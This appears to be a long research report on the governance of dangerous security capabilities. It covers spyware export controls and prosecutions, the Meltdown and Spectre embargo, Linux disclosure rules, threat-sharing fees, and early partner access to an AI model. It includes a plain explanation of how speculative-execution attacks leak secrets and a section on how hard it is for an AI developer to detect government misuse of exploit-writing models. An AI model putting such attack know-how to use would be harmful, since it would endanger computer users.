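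Governments first tried export controls. In 2013 the roughly 40 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on weapons and dual-use goods, agreed to restrict exports of systems used to create, deliver or operate "intrusion software". Each state writes these controls into its own law and decides which licences to grant.

Security researchers objected that the wording also covered their work. A researcher may have to send an exploit, or describe how to build one, to explain a serious flaw to a software maker abroad. Penetration testers also use tools that resemble an attacker's. When the US government proposed its version in 2015, security companies warned that they might need licences to report flaws across borders or even to discuss them with their own foreign staff. That year HP, which then ran ZDI, withdrew as a sponsor of a Pwn2Own contest in Japan because of legal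 uncertainty. The complaint was largely justified, and in 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and responses to cyberattacks. The American rules did not take effect until 2022.

The years of argument over the Wassenaar Arrangement's controls on intrusion tools seem to have brought little benefit. Israel is not a member, though it follows the group's control lists. Italy is a member, and in 2015 it gave Hacking Team a general export licence, which it withdrew the next year. A licence shows that the exporting government approved of the customer, perhaps for diplomatic reasons, but not what the customer did afterwards.

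The United States had more influence because it could threaten the sellers' business. In November 2021 it put NSO on its Entity List, so American firms need a licence, usually refused, to supply NSO with technology. In March 2023 President Biden barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that posed a risk to national security or that foreign governments had used for abuses. This gave companies a financial reason to appear responsible, and Citizen Lab thinks Paragon shaped its public image with that in mind.

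The results are mixed, and pressure on sellers through a large customer lasts only as long as that customer is willing to maintain it. NSO survived, and an American investment group took control of it in 2025. A US company bought Paragon in December 2024 for a reported $500 million, plus up to $400 million later. A White House review stalled Paragon's contract with ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, in late 2024, but the government later reversed the freeze, as Blueprint for Free Speech noted.

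Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to bring together governments, companies and researchers concerned about commercial hacking tools. Under its voluntary code of practice, published in April 2025, states should control exports, supervise their own use of these tools and help victims. The code has no penalties. More than 20 states endorsed it, but Israel did not. The code may help officials who already want stricter rules, but there is little sign so far that it has changed what unwilling governments do.

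European criminal courts have so far produced convictions in one spyware case. In February 2026 a Greek court convicted four executives linked to Intellexa, the company that sold the Predator spyware used against the journalist Thanasis Koukakis. Rijtano calls it the first conviction of its kind in Europe. The court suspended the sentences pending an appeal, and nobody has identified the people who ordered the surveillance.

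### What carries over to a hosted AI model

The greatest difference is that an AI developer can normally read the requests sent to its servers, whereas Paragon couldn't see what Italy did with Graphite. The developer loses that advantage if a government runs the model on its own closed network or insists on zero data retention. It would then have to rely on promises and on logs it can't inspect, as Paragon did.

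A developer's power to cut off access sets it apart from NSO less than it seems, because NSO could also disconnect its customers and sometimes did. That power was of limited use because NSO often didn't learn of abuse in time and lost money whenever it disconnected a customer. A developer may find out sooner, but it also earns money from the customers it supervises, and a government customer may be able to regulate it or retaliate against it.

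Even complete logs of a model's use may not identify the victim or expose an exploit developer who sells to a broker. A Pegasus customer has to specify a phone to attack, but someone who asks a model for an exploit against a messaging app doesn't have to say whose phone it will be used on. If the user described the work as authorised testing, the model's developer would again depend on the buyer's definition of what is authorised.

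Outsiders would probably find misuse harder to trace as well. Citizen Lab could trace Graphite because Paragon's customers used servers with recognisable features, and attacks on many victims left similar evidence. An exploit that a model wrote for a single customer might resemble no other and carry no sign of which model wrote it. WhatsApp or Apple might catch the attack and warn the victim, but the warning would not identify the customer responsible.

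A defender program can also return only findings and patches, as some of Anthropic's products do. Spyware can't be limited this way, because its purpose is to break into someone else's phone. The spyware record is therefore much more relevant to tiers that allow exploit writing than to a scanner that returns fixes, and it is most relevant when the user is an intelligence agency whose targets are secret.

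## Who learned of Meltdown and Spectre early, and what did it cost the others?

Those told about a flaw under embargo usually want time to fix it, so most complaints about embargoes come from people who weren't told. In June 2017 Google privately told three chip makers about flaws, later named Meltdown and Spectre, that affected almost every modern processor. A growing group of companies then prepared fixes in secret for seven months. Many cloud firms, several operating-system projects and the American government's cyber-response team learned of the flaws from the news.

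### What the flaws allowed

A processor often has to wait for data from memory. To save time, it predicts which instructions a program will need next and runs them in advance, a technique called speculative execution. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results. But any data it fetched stays in the cache, a small store of fast memory, and a program can detect this by timing reads from different places in memory.

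This lets an attacker read a secret one byte at a time. Suppose the byte is 65. The attacker gets the processor to speculatively run instructions that read one of 256 places in memory, chosen by the byte's value, so they read number 65. The processor throws the result away, but when the attacker times a read of each place, number 65 is the fastest.

Meltdown lets an attacker's program read memory reserved for the operating system. In a Spectre attack, the attacker manipulates the processor's predictions about which instructions to run next, so that another program exposes its data. Passwords and encryption keys were among the secrets at risk (Fortune, 2018). An attacker first had to run code on the victim's machine, which is hard on most computers but easy on a cloud server, where strangers rent space on the same chip.

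No single company could fix Meltdown and Spectre. For Meltdown, operating-system makers had to hide the memory of the kernel (the core of the system) from running programs, which required large changes to the kernel and slowed computers down. One form of Spectre needed operating-system changes and new microcode, the low-level instructions that a chip maker can update. Cloud firms then had to install all of these fixes on their servers.

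### Seven months of secrecy

Much of the public evidence comes from Congress. The House Energy and Commerce Committee questioned seven companies in January 2018, and the Senate Commerce Committee later questioned twelve and held a hearing in July.

Google's flaw-hunting team, Project Zero, normally gives companies 90 days before it publishes a flaw. Intel (2018) told the House committee that the team extended this deadline to 9 January 2018 after consulting the firms developing fixes. The chip makers told others in stages. Kim (2018) testified that Arm learned of the flaws on 1 June and within ten days told the customers that design their own chips around its technology, because only they could check those designs. Customers that use Arm's finished designs learned of the flaws in January.

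Linux developers, whose system runs much of the cloud, had a harder time. In *Kernel hacking behind closed doors*, Linux developer Gleixner (2019) says Microsoft and Apple were first notified in August, when the message about Linux was "Don't worry about Linux, we are taking care of that". Red Hat and SUSE, which sell versions of Linux, learned in September, but Intel gave each its own team and did not let them talk to each other.

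Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior kernel developer, said at a conference covered by eWeek that some kernel developers first heard rumours of the flaw on 25 October, and only because a large operating-system company had pressed Intel to tell them. Intel told kernel developers about Spectre on 21 December and let the Linux companies share what they knew with each other in the last week of that month. According to Kroah-Hartman, Intel never told Oracle, and it excluded Debian, a widely used version of Linux that volunteers maintain.

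The secret leaked through the repair work, because Linux developers post and debate their changes in public. The first Meltdown patches appeared in October with a cover story that they fixed a lesser weakness. Observers then noticed that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and usually blocks changes that slow it down, was accepting these. One observer, quoted in *14th January 2018* (Willison, 2018), thought the work looked like a security patch "being readied under pressure from a deadline". Seletskiy (2018), the head of a company that sells its own version of Linux, believed a patch from the chip maker AMD had added to the rumours. The Register published a story on 2 January, and Google released the details the next day, six days earlier than planned.

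### Who was ready on 3 January

Intel, AMD, Arm, Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon all knew well before publication. The Chinese computer maker Lenovo and the Chinese cloud provider Alibaba did too, according to *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Fox Business. The Senate committee later confirmed that Huawei had also known, according to CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles*. Huawei designs chips based on Arm's technology, so it may have been among the customers Arm told in June.

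According to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*, none of the seven companies the House questioned had told US-CERT or the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) about the flaws before they became public. US-CERT is the Department of Homeland Security's response team, and CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University, helps researchers and software makers coordinate disclosures. Of the twelve companies the Senate questioned, only IBM reported contacting the US government beforehand, according to MeriTalk. IBM's warning evidently did not reach the Homeland Security staff, who said they learned of the flaws from the news.

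| Group | When it learned | Position on 3 January 2018 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Microsoft, Amazon | June to August 2017; accounts differ | Soon said their cloud customers were largely protected | Some Windows updates stopped AMD computers from starting |
| Lenovo | Before 3 January; exact date unclear | Published advice for customers that day | Some of its machines running SUSE became unusable after updates |
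| Linux kernel developers | Late October (Meltdown); 21 December (Spectre) | Meltdown fix largely done, Spectre fixes not | Three rival sets of Spectre patches, all broken |
| FreeBSD | Late December | No fix ready | Meltdown fix took more than a month |
| OpenBSD | No advance notice | No fix ready | First Meltdown fix a few days after FreeBSD's |
| DragonFly BSD | No advance notice | No fix ready | Fixes within about 48 hours |
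| DigitalOcean | No advance notice | Could not fully assess its exposure | Still testing a fix on 19 January |
| Joyent, Rackspace | No advance notice | Unprepared | Still working on fixes in late January |
| US-CERT, CERT/CC | 3 January | No guidance prepared | US-CERT first linked to advice that only a new chip would fully remove the flaws |

For the smaller cloud firms, the harm was mostly lost time and disruption. Tung reported in *Meltdown-Spectre* that DigitalOcean told customers on 3 January that Intel's strict embargo had limited its understanding of the problem. Joyent's technology chief complained that others had had "a six-month head start". In *The effect of Meltdown and Spectre in our communities*, Edge (2018) described a conference panel where Katie McLaughlin of the small provider Divio said her company had switched off access to many functions, so its customers' sites stayed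 online but could not be updated. Three weeks later its platform had still not fully recovered. Many small providers had to wait for someone else to build a repaired kernel, which large providers could do themselves.

Of the three BSD projects, which develop open-source operating systems separate from Linux, DragonFly was the first to finish its Meltdown fix, although it had no advance notice. This suggests that how long a project took depended at least as much on its code and available developers as on a week or two of warning. FreeBSD's security officer, Tetlow (2018), in *Response to Meltdown and Spectre*, blamed late notice for the delay, and on 8 January hoped to finish writing the Meltdown fix that week. It took much longer, according to Phoronix's *OpenBSD Gets Mitigated For Meltdown CPU Vulnerability*. Sherrill (2018), in *Intel vulnerability discussion*, argued that without the embargo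 DragonFly could have had its fix almost six months sooner. That estimate is probably too generous, since by January DragonFly's developers could study the Linux patches, which did not exist in June.

OpenBSD's leader, Theo de Raadt, called the process "selective disclosure" that favoured only "Tier-1" companies, according to Slashdot's *OpenBSD's De Raadt Pans 'Incredibly Bad' Disclsoure of Intel CPU Bug*. Coordinators may have had a specific reason to exclude OpenBSD, since they sometimes withhold a flaw from a software maker whose disclosure policy conflicts with the embargo. After Meltdown, when someone leaked another chip flaw to de Raadt, he pushed to publish it as soon as possible, according to isopenbsdsecu.re's *Embargoes handling*, which criticises him but does not accuse him of breaking an embargo he had accepted. That episode came too late to explain the 2017 decision, and concern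 about conflicting disclosure policies would not explain the exclusion of Debian or DigitalOcean.

Some companies that had early notice still released faulty fixes. Intel's microcode made some computers unstable. One of Microsoft's first Meltdown updates for Windows 7 let any user read the kernel's memory and take complete control of the machine, which was worse than the flaw it was meant to fix. Some people who had to wait therefore avoided the worst patches.

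### Intel's defence

Intel told the House committee that it had disclosed the flaws only to companies that could help protect users. It argued that telling more of the industry would probably not have sped up the fixes, but would have raised the risk of a leak before they were ready. It had also planned to brief governments before 9 January, but said the early publication prevented this.

The first argument has some support. The embargo lasted 216 of its planned 222 days. Kees Cook, a Google engineer who worked on the Linux fixes, thought the embargo had gone relatively well and that the real problem was who had been notified. He pointed out that if the news had broken in July, everyone would have waited months for any fix.

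But Intel also restricted communication among companies that already knew, which is much harder to defend. Keeping Red Hat, SUSE and Canonical apart stopped them from checking each other's work, and each came up with a different solution. It also did not reduce the number of companies holding the secret. A short list of recipients could not have prevented the exposure that happened, because Linux developers had to change public code while outsiders were watching.

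The plan to brief governments was too late to be much use. Intel had known about the flaws for seven months and, six days before their planned publication, had still not told US-CERT. Microsoft has a program that warns qualified governments five days before it publishes a flaw. On that schedule, they would have heard about Meltdown on 4 January, a day after the public. According to techpartner.news' *Intel didn't tell US govt about Meltdown, Spectre until they went public*, Intel said it saw no need to tell the American authorities because hackers had not exploited the flaws. Companies usually impose embargoes on flaws they think nobody has exploited yet, so this reasoning would exclude governments from nearly all embargoes.

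Intel had better support for its claim that the risk to power stations and similar sites was probably low. It said industrial control computers seldom run untrusted code, and independent experts also considered shared cloud servers the main danger.

Nobody has shown that any early recipient misused the information. The suspicion about China rests on what its government could have done. Jake Williams, a former employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), told the Journal it was a "near certainty" that Beijing knew what Intel had told its Chinese partners, because the authorities there routinely monitor such communications. Alibaba called the idea that it had shared the information "speculative and baseless", and Lenovo pointed to its non-disclosure agreement. The lack of evidence is only slightly reassuring, since Arm admitted that it had no way to detect whether anyone had exploited the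 flaws.

### How many people should know?

Intel said it had followed CERT/CC's guide to coordinated disclosure, among other standards. Art Manion, whose team wrote the guide, told the Senate in July that the process had been "reasonably successful". He praised the competing chip makers for cooperating, but thought the process had put too much emphasis on preventing leaks.

In *Written Testimony of Art Manion*, Manion (2018) described three groups that might receive early warning of a flaw. The companies whose original designs contain the flaw have to hear first, followed by the makers of products built on those designs, such as operating systems. In rare cases, a coordinator should also warn major service providers and the people who protect critical infrastructure, mainly so that the news does not surprise them. Many organisations that had no warning of Meltdown spent January trying to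 understand it, and Manion thought this diverted them from problems that may have been more urgent.

CERT/CC normally tells more parties than Intel and its partners did, and accepts that some will leak. Manion knew of only "a few leaks" by organisations CERT/CC had notified, over 30 years and tens of thousands of cases. Most of those cases were probably much smaller than Meltdown, so an embargo that includes half the computer industry could be far more likely to leak. He recommended shorter embargoes when more parties are involved, and doubted that a secret of this size could normally be kept for so long.

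Each extra recipient can protect its own users but puts everyone else's at slightly more risk. Suppose a cloud firm serves 1% of affected users, and advance notice would spare them two weeks of exposure. If the firm learns of the flaws two months before the planned disclosure date, a leak could expose everybody for 60 days, so telling the firm reduces total exposure only if its chance of causing a leak is below about 1 in 430. If it learns two weeks before that date, the most a leak could add is 14 days of exposure, and the threshold rises to 1 in 100.

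By this calculation, a coordinator should tell the largest firms first, even if it has no wish to favour them, and many smaller ones shortly before publication. Anthropic faces the same choice whenever Mythos finds a flaw in a component that many companies use, because the maintainer can write the patch but others usually have to install it too.

### New rules for choosing recipients

The chip makers changed their behaviour within months. Arm told the US government in advance about a further variant of Spectre, published in May 2018, and gave the affected users of its finished designs about a month's notice. Foreshadow, another flaw in Intel's chips, followed in August. Gleixner wrote in *Handling of embargoed security issues* that this time Intel had told Linux developers reasonably early and let everyone involved talk to each other. He still found problems, but called them a minor nuisance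 compared with Meltdown.

Linux developers then wrote down how they wanted companies to share undisclosed hardware flaws with them. Under the process in the Linux kernel documentation's *Embargoed hardware issues*, a company reports a flaw to a team of three senior developers, including Torvalds. The team sets up an encrypted mailing list for that flaw and picks the first developers to work on it. The kernel community cannot sign a non-disclosure agreement because it is not a legal body, so the developers promise secrecy under a written memorandum instead. Anyone who breaks the promise loses access to that case and all future ones.

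The company should name everyone else who knows about the flaw, so that they can work together. If the developers need an expert from outside those organisations, the company has five working days to object, and silence counts as consent. This removes much of the control that Intel had in 2017 over who could talk to whom. When the embargo ends, the fixes become public for everyone at once, from Red Hat to a tiny volunteer project, although a company whose staff helped write them has had time to prepare.

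Some hardware companies were reluctant. In a note attached to the new process, Linux kernel developers quoted an employee whose manager did not want to "bet his job" on the mailing list staying secret. The developers replied that this company had itself leaked many times and the kernel's security team never had, but they did not name the company, so outsiders can't check.

Linux already had a better system for ordinary software flaws. The linux-distros mailing list warns distributions, the organisations that package Linux for users, about these flaws. *accepting new members to (linux-)distros lists* (Solar Designer, 2017) set out the membership rules in June 2017, the month the chip makers learned of Meltdown. The present rules, in Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*, require an applicant to have users outside its own organisation and at least a year's record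 of releasing security fixes within ten days of a flaw becoming public. Someone already trusted has to vouch for the applicant, and the community debates each application in public. Members also have to share the work of running the list.

Under these rules, members qualify by how quickly they fix vulnerabilities, so volunteer projects such as Debian, Arch and Gentoo are included alongside Microsoft and Amazon. FreeBSD and NetBSD belong to a slightly wider list, while OpenBSD is on neither list. A cloud firm that builds Linux only for its own servers does not qualify.

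Members of the list may not warn their customers, or even colleagues elsewhere in the same organisation. They may secretly protect their own essential systems before publication only in rare, extreme cases. Under the Meltdown embargo, by contrast, the largest cloud firms could protect their customers before their competitors knew there was a problem. Embargoes on the list may last no more than 14 days, and preferably less than seven. This limits leaks, but makes the list unusable for a chip flaw that takes months to fix.

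FIRST, an international forum of incident-response teams, gave broader advice for cases that involve many companies in its *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020). The guidelines recommend that software makers publish their disclosure policies, consider tracking the outside components in their own products, and use a coordinator where it would help. They warn that one maker's patch can reveal the same flaw in another's product. They recommend a reasonable embargo but don't set a standard length, as PortSwigger's *Best practice playbook expanded to include clear comms, safe harbor clauses* noted.

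All of this is sensible but voluntary, and FIRST had published an earlier version in June 2017. Manion said the existing guidance already allowed for warning governments sooner. The companies could have followed it without new rules.

### Dirty Frag: did smaller parties fare better in 2026?

In late April 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim privately reported Dirty Frag, a pair of Linux flaws that let someone with limited access to a machine take full control of it. He also sent patches to a mailing list for Linux networking developers. On 7 May he gave the details and a working exploit to the linux-distros list under a five-day embargo, according to the timeline quoted in *Dirty Frag Vulnerability Made Public Early*.

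The embargo failed the same day. Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026) reported that an unrelated third party had published an exploit for one of the flaws, so Hyunwoo Kim asked the distributions for their agreement and released everything. According to The Record, he wrote that no patch existed at that point. Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* said even the major distributions were rushing to produce fixes.

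Small distributions on the list therefore did no worse than Red Hat, but only because nobody was ready. The third party's identity is unknown. A list member could have leaked the exploit, but would have had less than a day to do it. It is at least as likely that someone worked out the flaw from the patches, as observers had with Meltdown.

A week earlier, the distributions had received too little warning of another Linux flaw, Copy Fail. A researcher reported it to the kernel's security team on 23 March, and a fix entered the main version of Linux on 1 April, according to UCLA (2026). Yet CERT-EU's *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel ("Copy Fail")* (2026) warned that no distribution had shipped the fix when the flaw became public on 29 April. A reliable exploit was available within 24 hours. CERT/CC (2026) dates its notices to SUSE and NixOS, a smaller distribution, to 6 May, a week after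 publication.

Both were software flaws, so they don't show how chip makers would now treat a firm like Joyent. For Linux distributions, though, the gap between insiders and outsiders has narrowed a great deal since 2017. The new problem is that insiders also get less time to prepare. Those told early about Meltdown had months, while everyone else had none. With Dirty Frag, linux-distros members had a few hours, which was too little for even the best-staffed distribution to test and ship a kernel update.

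## Do fees and membership levels shut small defenders out of threat sharing?

Membership fees probably keep some small organisations out of threat sharing. Linux distributions can join the linux-distros list by fixing flaws quickly and helping to run it, but banks, hospitals and local governments usually have to pay for early warnings, because the groups that share them charge for membership. The cheapest memberships may still cost less than the staff time needed to use them, and some groups release urgent warnings to everyone within a few days.

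### How a warning travels

In 1998 a US presidential directive called on each critical industry to set up an organisation to share information about threats. The finance industry's group, FS-ISAC, started a year later and says its members have combined assets of $100 trillion. Health-ISAC serves the health sector. The nonprofit Center for Internet Security (CIS) runs MS-ISAC for US state, local, tribal and territorial governments, including public schools and utilities. The Cyber Threat Alliance is made up of security companies that compete for customers but share data about attacks so that all their products can block the attacks.

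Suppose a bank catches criminals sending its staff an infected file. It can give FS-ISAC the file's digital fingerprint and the internet addresses the criminals used. FS-ISAC checks these against other sources and sends members an alert that doesn't name the bank, so they can block the file and addresses. FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules* also allow members to submit unpublished flaws and ways to exploit them, so a leaked alert could expose these findings.

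The sender decides how far a warning may travel by giving it a colour under the Traffic Light Protocol, which a British government agency devised in the early 2000s. At FS-ISAC the colours mean:

- RED: only the original recipients may see it.
- AMBER: recipients may tell colleagues who need to know, and contractors who help protect the organisation and have promised confidentiality.
- GREEN: recipients may also tell peers and trusted partners in government and other critical industries, but may not post it publicly.
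- WHITE: anyone may see it.

FIRST's *TRAFFIC LIGHT PROTOCOL (TLP)* (2022), version 2.0 of the standard, calls the last category CLEAR. According to doc.surf, the standard also has a stricter form of AMBER that limits a warning to the recipient's organisation, while ordinary AMBER lets recipients tell clients who need to know.

FS-ISAC treats anything without a colour label as AMBER. A small bank outside the group can therefore miss a warning because the sender forgot to label it, even if the sender would have been happy to share it with everyone.

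The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) relies on trust, since its colour labels can't prevent anyone from forwarding a message. In October 2022, Brazil's national incident-response team listed "how to avoid TLP:AMBER becoming a TLP:GREEN in practice" among the questions the protocol's working group still had to address (CERT.br, 2022).

### What a membership costs and buys

FS-ISAC bases its fees on each firm's exposure to cyber risk, using figures such as assets and revenue, but doesn't list the amounts on its membership pages. Health-ISAC publishes its prices, and the Center for Internet Security (CIS) publishes those for MS-ISAC in *Upholding U.S. SLTT Resilience with Affordable Services*. The Alliance charges according to a company's global revenue and membership type.

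| Group | Annual fee | What a higher fee buys | What non-members get |
|---|---|---|---|
| FS-ISAC | No published amounts | More logins, automated feeds, committee seats | GREEN and WHITE information that members pass on; small US institutions can enrol for critical notices only |
| Health-ISAC | $2,400 to $95,000, by revenue | Nothing extra | No commitment on its membership page |
| MS-ISAC | $1,495 to $29,995, by operating budget | Same core services; extra tools cost more | Urgent advisories, usually within 72 hours; reports after about two weeks |
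| Cyber Threat Alliance | Varies by revenue and type of membership | A guaranteed board seat for the top category | Members' research once they publish it, often 24 to 72 hours later |

FS-ISAC has nine membership levels and promises critical vulnerability notices, technical reports and unlimited use of its chat service at every level. The lowest level includes only one login to the platform that holds the alerts, while the highest includes unlimited logins. The top four levels include automated feeds, which load the details of an attack straight into a firm's defences. Members at the next three levels can buy the feeds for an extra fee. The feeds aren't listed for the bottom two, so a small bank's staff may have to copy the details by hand.

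FS-ISAC can also restrict an alert to certain membership levels, but it doesn't publish how often it does. It lists a place on the regional committees that guide its intelligence work as a benefit for only the top five levels, which gives the smallest firms less say in what the analysts look for. Health-ISAC gives every member the same benefits, so a group can evidently operate without such levels.

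For outsiders, delay is often a bigger problem than complete exclusion. The Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC® Membership FAQ* describes a free public feed of attack indicators, but these come from open sources or from attacks that MS-ISAC no longer sees among its members. The Cyber Threat Alliance (2025) advertises its one-to-three-day lead as a reason to join. Three days can be a long time, because a reliable exploit for the Copy Fail flaw was available within one day. Copy Fail was public, though, and outsiders lose most when a warning concerns an attack that nobody has described publicly.

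### MS-ISAC starts charging

MS-ISAC received federal money from 2005, and its members paid nothing. On 6 March 2025 the government cancelled funding for ten categories of its work, including threat analysis and help with incidents. CIS temporarily paid for this work, and the remaining federal support ended on 30 September. The government said that its priorities had changed and that the work duplicated other federal programs, according to Government Technology's *Texas Purchases Statewide MS-ISAC Membership Under New Model*.

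Since then, an organisation can pay for its own membership or its state can pay for everyone. Statewide membership costs from $175,000 a year for a state with under a million people to $850,000 for one with 15 to 25 million. StateTech's *States Step Up as MS-ISAC Moves to Paid Model* (2026) counted eleven states with statewide membership on 3 February. Later that month, Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026) reported that 16 states and territories had paid or nearly completed the process. Another eight had paid for their state agencies only, and about 3,000 organisations had joined individually.

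MS-ISAC had just over 19,000 members at its peak under the free system. CIS says that statewide memberships now cover nearly 28,000 organisations, "far surpassing" that peak. But this figure counts every organisation that is eligible through a state that has paid, even if the organisation has never heard of MS-ISAC, so it doesn't show how many receive the warnings.

CIS doesn't appear to have published a list of who left, but its figures allow a rough estimate. The paying states have 38% of the US population. If the roughly 18,000 former members were spread in proportion to population, about 6,800 would be in those states. Adding the 3,000 individual members gives 9,800, which leaves roughly 8,000 former members, more than four in ten, without paid membership. The real number could be quite different, since some individual members may be new and the eight partial state memberships also cover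 some agencies.

States that don't pay for membership may still need threat sharing. Nevada suffered a crippling cyberattack in 2025 but was on neither list of paying states in February. Its agencies and towns could still join individually.

A town covered by a statewide membership can lose its place because of a state budget decision. Under the August agreement published by MS-ISAC (2026), a local member stays in good standing only if the state funding its membership has paid. Texas, for example, bought membership for more than 6,000 organisations until November 2026. Losing membership could also affect a town's access to AI tools if OpenAI limits its pilot with MS-ISAC to paying members.

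The Center for Internet Security (CIS) concluded in *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* that charging for membership had a "minimal" overall effect on its threat intelligence, and that some effects were positive. CIS sells the memberships, so it has an interest in reaching that conclusion. It may still be right about the quality of what members receive, but organisations that have stopped receiving the intelligence don't benefit from its quality.

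### Why not send every warning to everyone?

In 2003 Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn published an economic model of sharing security information. They showed that firms that share can each get the same protection for less money. But each firm is tempted to use what the others provide without contributing. Without an incentive to contribute, firms stop sharing and invest too little in security.

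Suppose a bank spends $500 of staff time writing up an attack, and the warning saves 1,000 other members an average of $20 each. The other members gain $20,000 in total, but the bank is $500 worse off. It will share only if it has another reason to, such as an obligation or the expectation that others will return the favour.

The Cyber Threat Alliance requires its members to contribute data. "You have to actually give in order to receive," its head, Michael Daniel, told SiliconANGLE (2018), when members were sharing more than 65,000 packages of data a day. Computerworld reported that the Alliance awarded points for the value of what members shared and required each to earn at least 10,000 a day. This deters free riders much more directly than a fee, but it could exclude a small security company that sees few attacks. *How Threat Sharing Hones Your Competitive Edge* (Daniel, 2025) argues that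 sharing raw data does a company little commercial harm, because its advantage comes mainly from how it analyses and uses the data. That leaves open whether sharing also strengthens firms that are already dominant.

A closed group may also make people more honest. Daniel told Palo Alto Networks about a call during the 2017 WannaCry attack, when everyone thought the malware was spreading by email. Members compared what they were and weren't seeing. Security companies might be reluctant to admit in front of customers that they weren't seeing something. This is only one story, though, and Daniel heads a group that depends on sharing.

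Membership fees pay for analysts, which matters, but they don't prevent free riding or make members candid. FS-ISAC members submit information voluntarily, so a bank can pay every year and report nothing. Members can be candid because FS-ISAC vets applicants, hides the source of each report and restricts who may pass it on, and it could apply the same safeguards to a small bank that paid nothing.

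Sending a finished warning to one more organisation costs almost nothing. Suppose a school district would gain $1,000 a year in protection from MS-ISAC's warnings but has to pay $1,495. It stays out and loses the $1,000, while MS-ISAC saves almost nothing. Other people lose too, since criminals who take over the district's email can use it to deceive parents and other schools. This argument doesn't apply to incident response, where each additional member may need hours of staff time.

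There are good reasons to restrict some warnings. Each extra recipient is another possible source of a leak, and criminals who learn that defenders have spotted one of their servers can switch to another. But a member's ability to pay is weak evidence that it will keep a secret.

### The same fee for a town and a bank

A town that spends $30,000 a year on security would need about 5% of that budget for MS-ISAC's lowest fee, $1,495. A large bank with a $500 million security budget that paid $100,000 to a group like FS-ISAC would spend only 0.02% of its budget, so the town's share would be about 250 times as large. Both budgets and the bank's fee are invented for illustration.

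Health-ISAC's published prices give a similar ratio. A clinic with $10 million in revenue pays $2,400, or $240 per million dollars of revenue, while a company with $100 billion pays $95,000, or 95 cents per million. But both get the same benefits, so in absolute terms the big members probably subsidise the small ones.

Staff time may cost a small organisation more than the fee. If an employee who costs $40 an hour spends half an hour on warnings every working day, that comes to about $5,000 a year, more than three times MS-ISAC's lowest fee. A town with no security staff might get little from free warnings unless someone also helped it act on them. Still, in a 2024 survey of American government bodies that CIS cites, 73% named insufficient funding as a security concern.

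### Waivers, free tiers and public money

MS-ISAC offers a hardship waiver to organisations with budgets under $25 million, but only for the first year. A village that couldn't afford $1,495 in 2025 may well be unable to afford it in 2026. Lasting discounts are more useful. Health-ISAC has special rates for nonprofits, which paid half the normal fee, starting at $1,200, on an older H-ISAC price list.

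Free tiers make more economic sense, because copying a warning costs almost nothing. In February Carlos Kizzee, who leads MS-ISAC's work with its members, described a free program, MS-ISAC Connect, that would let any eligible organisation see whatever data the centre generates. If it works that way, it would remove most of the disadvantage of not paying, at least for warnings. Kizzee said MS-ISAC was still working out what help non-payers would get after an attack.

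American institutions with less than $1 billion in assets can use FS-ISAC's narrower critical-notices option. It covers the worst emergencies but excludes the member platforms, where banks discuss attacks that FS-ISAC hasn't classed as critical. Banking Exchange's *FS-ISAC to share threat data through Fed* reported an arrangement to also distribute FS-ISAC's data through the Federal Reserve Banks. FS-ISAC's president at the time said this would broaden the organization's reach.

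Public funding reaches the most organisations for the least money per organisation. The federal partnership that ended in 2025 was worth $10 million, or about $550 for each of 18,000 members, though this may not have been the government's whole contribution. For a state with 15 to 25 million people, CIS puts the cost of statewide membership at $400 to $900 per organisation covered. Both figures are well below the lowest individual fee, and small towns don't have to find the money or apply for a waiver. But a single decision can end the funding for thousands of organisations at once, as it did in 2025.

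Governments can also provide services directly. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, scans community banks' internet-facing systems for free, according to Community Banking Connections' *Cybersecurity Risks and Resources*. A scan finds a bank's own weaknesses but doesn't show what criminals are doing to other banks.

The nonprofit Shadowserver relies partly on sponsors to fund its free daily reports about infected or exposed machines. Sponsors pay from $10,000 to more than $250,000 a year and can help decide which threats it tackles next, according to Shadowserver (2026). An earlier brochure also offered some sponsors early access to new types of report (Shadowserver, 2022). Large firms get a small head start and some influence, but other network owners don't have to pay for the basic warnings.

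FS-ISAC could help outsiders without changing its fees. It could ask senders to choose a colour for every warning, instead of treating unlabelled ones as AMBER, and ask again after a week whether an AMBER warning could become GREEN. Members could then pass more warnings to small banks outside the group, and senders could still keep sensitive details private.

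## Does early access entrench large firms?

A small firm left out of a threat-sharing group is less well protected, but one left out of an AI program could also lose customers if competitors that get the model first use it to improve their products. Most of Glasswing's launch partners already held strong positions in their markets. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with each other and with many smaller companies in cloud computing. CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, as do many companies that were not launch partners.

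The partners found and published many more flaws in their own products once they had early access to Mythos. But so far nobody has shown that this won them customers, and the sales figures that look like proof have other explanations.

### Earlier repair of the partners' own code

The best measurement comes from the public record of software flaws. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared 13 partners (the twelve at launch and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms, which can't use Anthropic's models. Before they had access, the partners each published an average of about 29 flaws a month. By September, their disclosures had risen about 120% relative to those of the Chinese firms. Finds credited to the partners' own security teams rose from about 4 to 32 a month per firm, so the firms were not just publishing old reports. The same analysis with a mock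 launch date a year earlier showed no such rise.

Chinese firms are a poor guide to competition, though, because few of them compete with CrowdStrike or Amazon for Western customers. Mosk also compared the partners with 26 large firms outside China, nine of them security vendors. The partners led this group by only about 40%, and the evidence for that lead is weaker.

That could mean excluded Western rivals nearly kept up, but the comparison stops in May because some of the 26 may have joined Glasswing in June. The lead over the Chinese firms was also modest in the first two months of access, at about 27% and then 68%, before growing over the summer. The lead over Western rivals might have grown too if they had stayed out of Glasswing.

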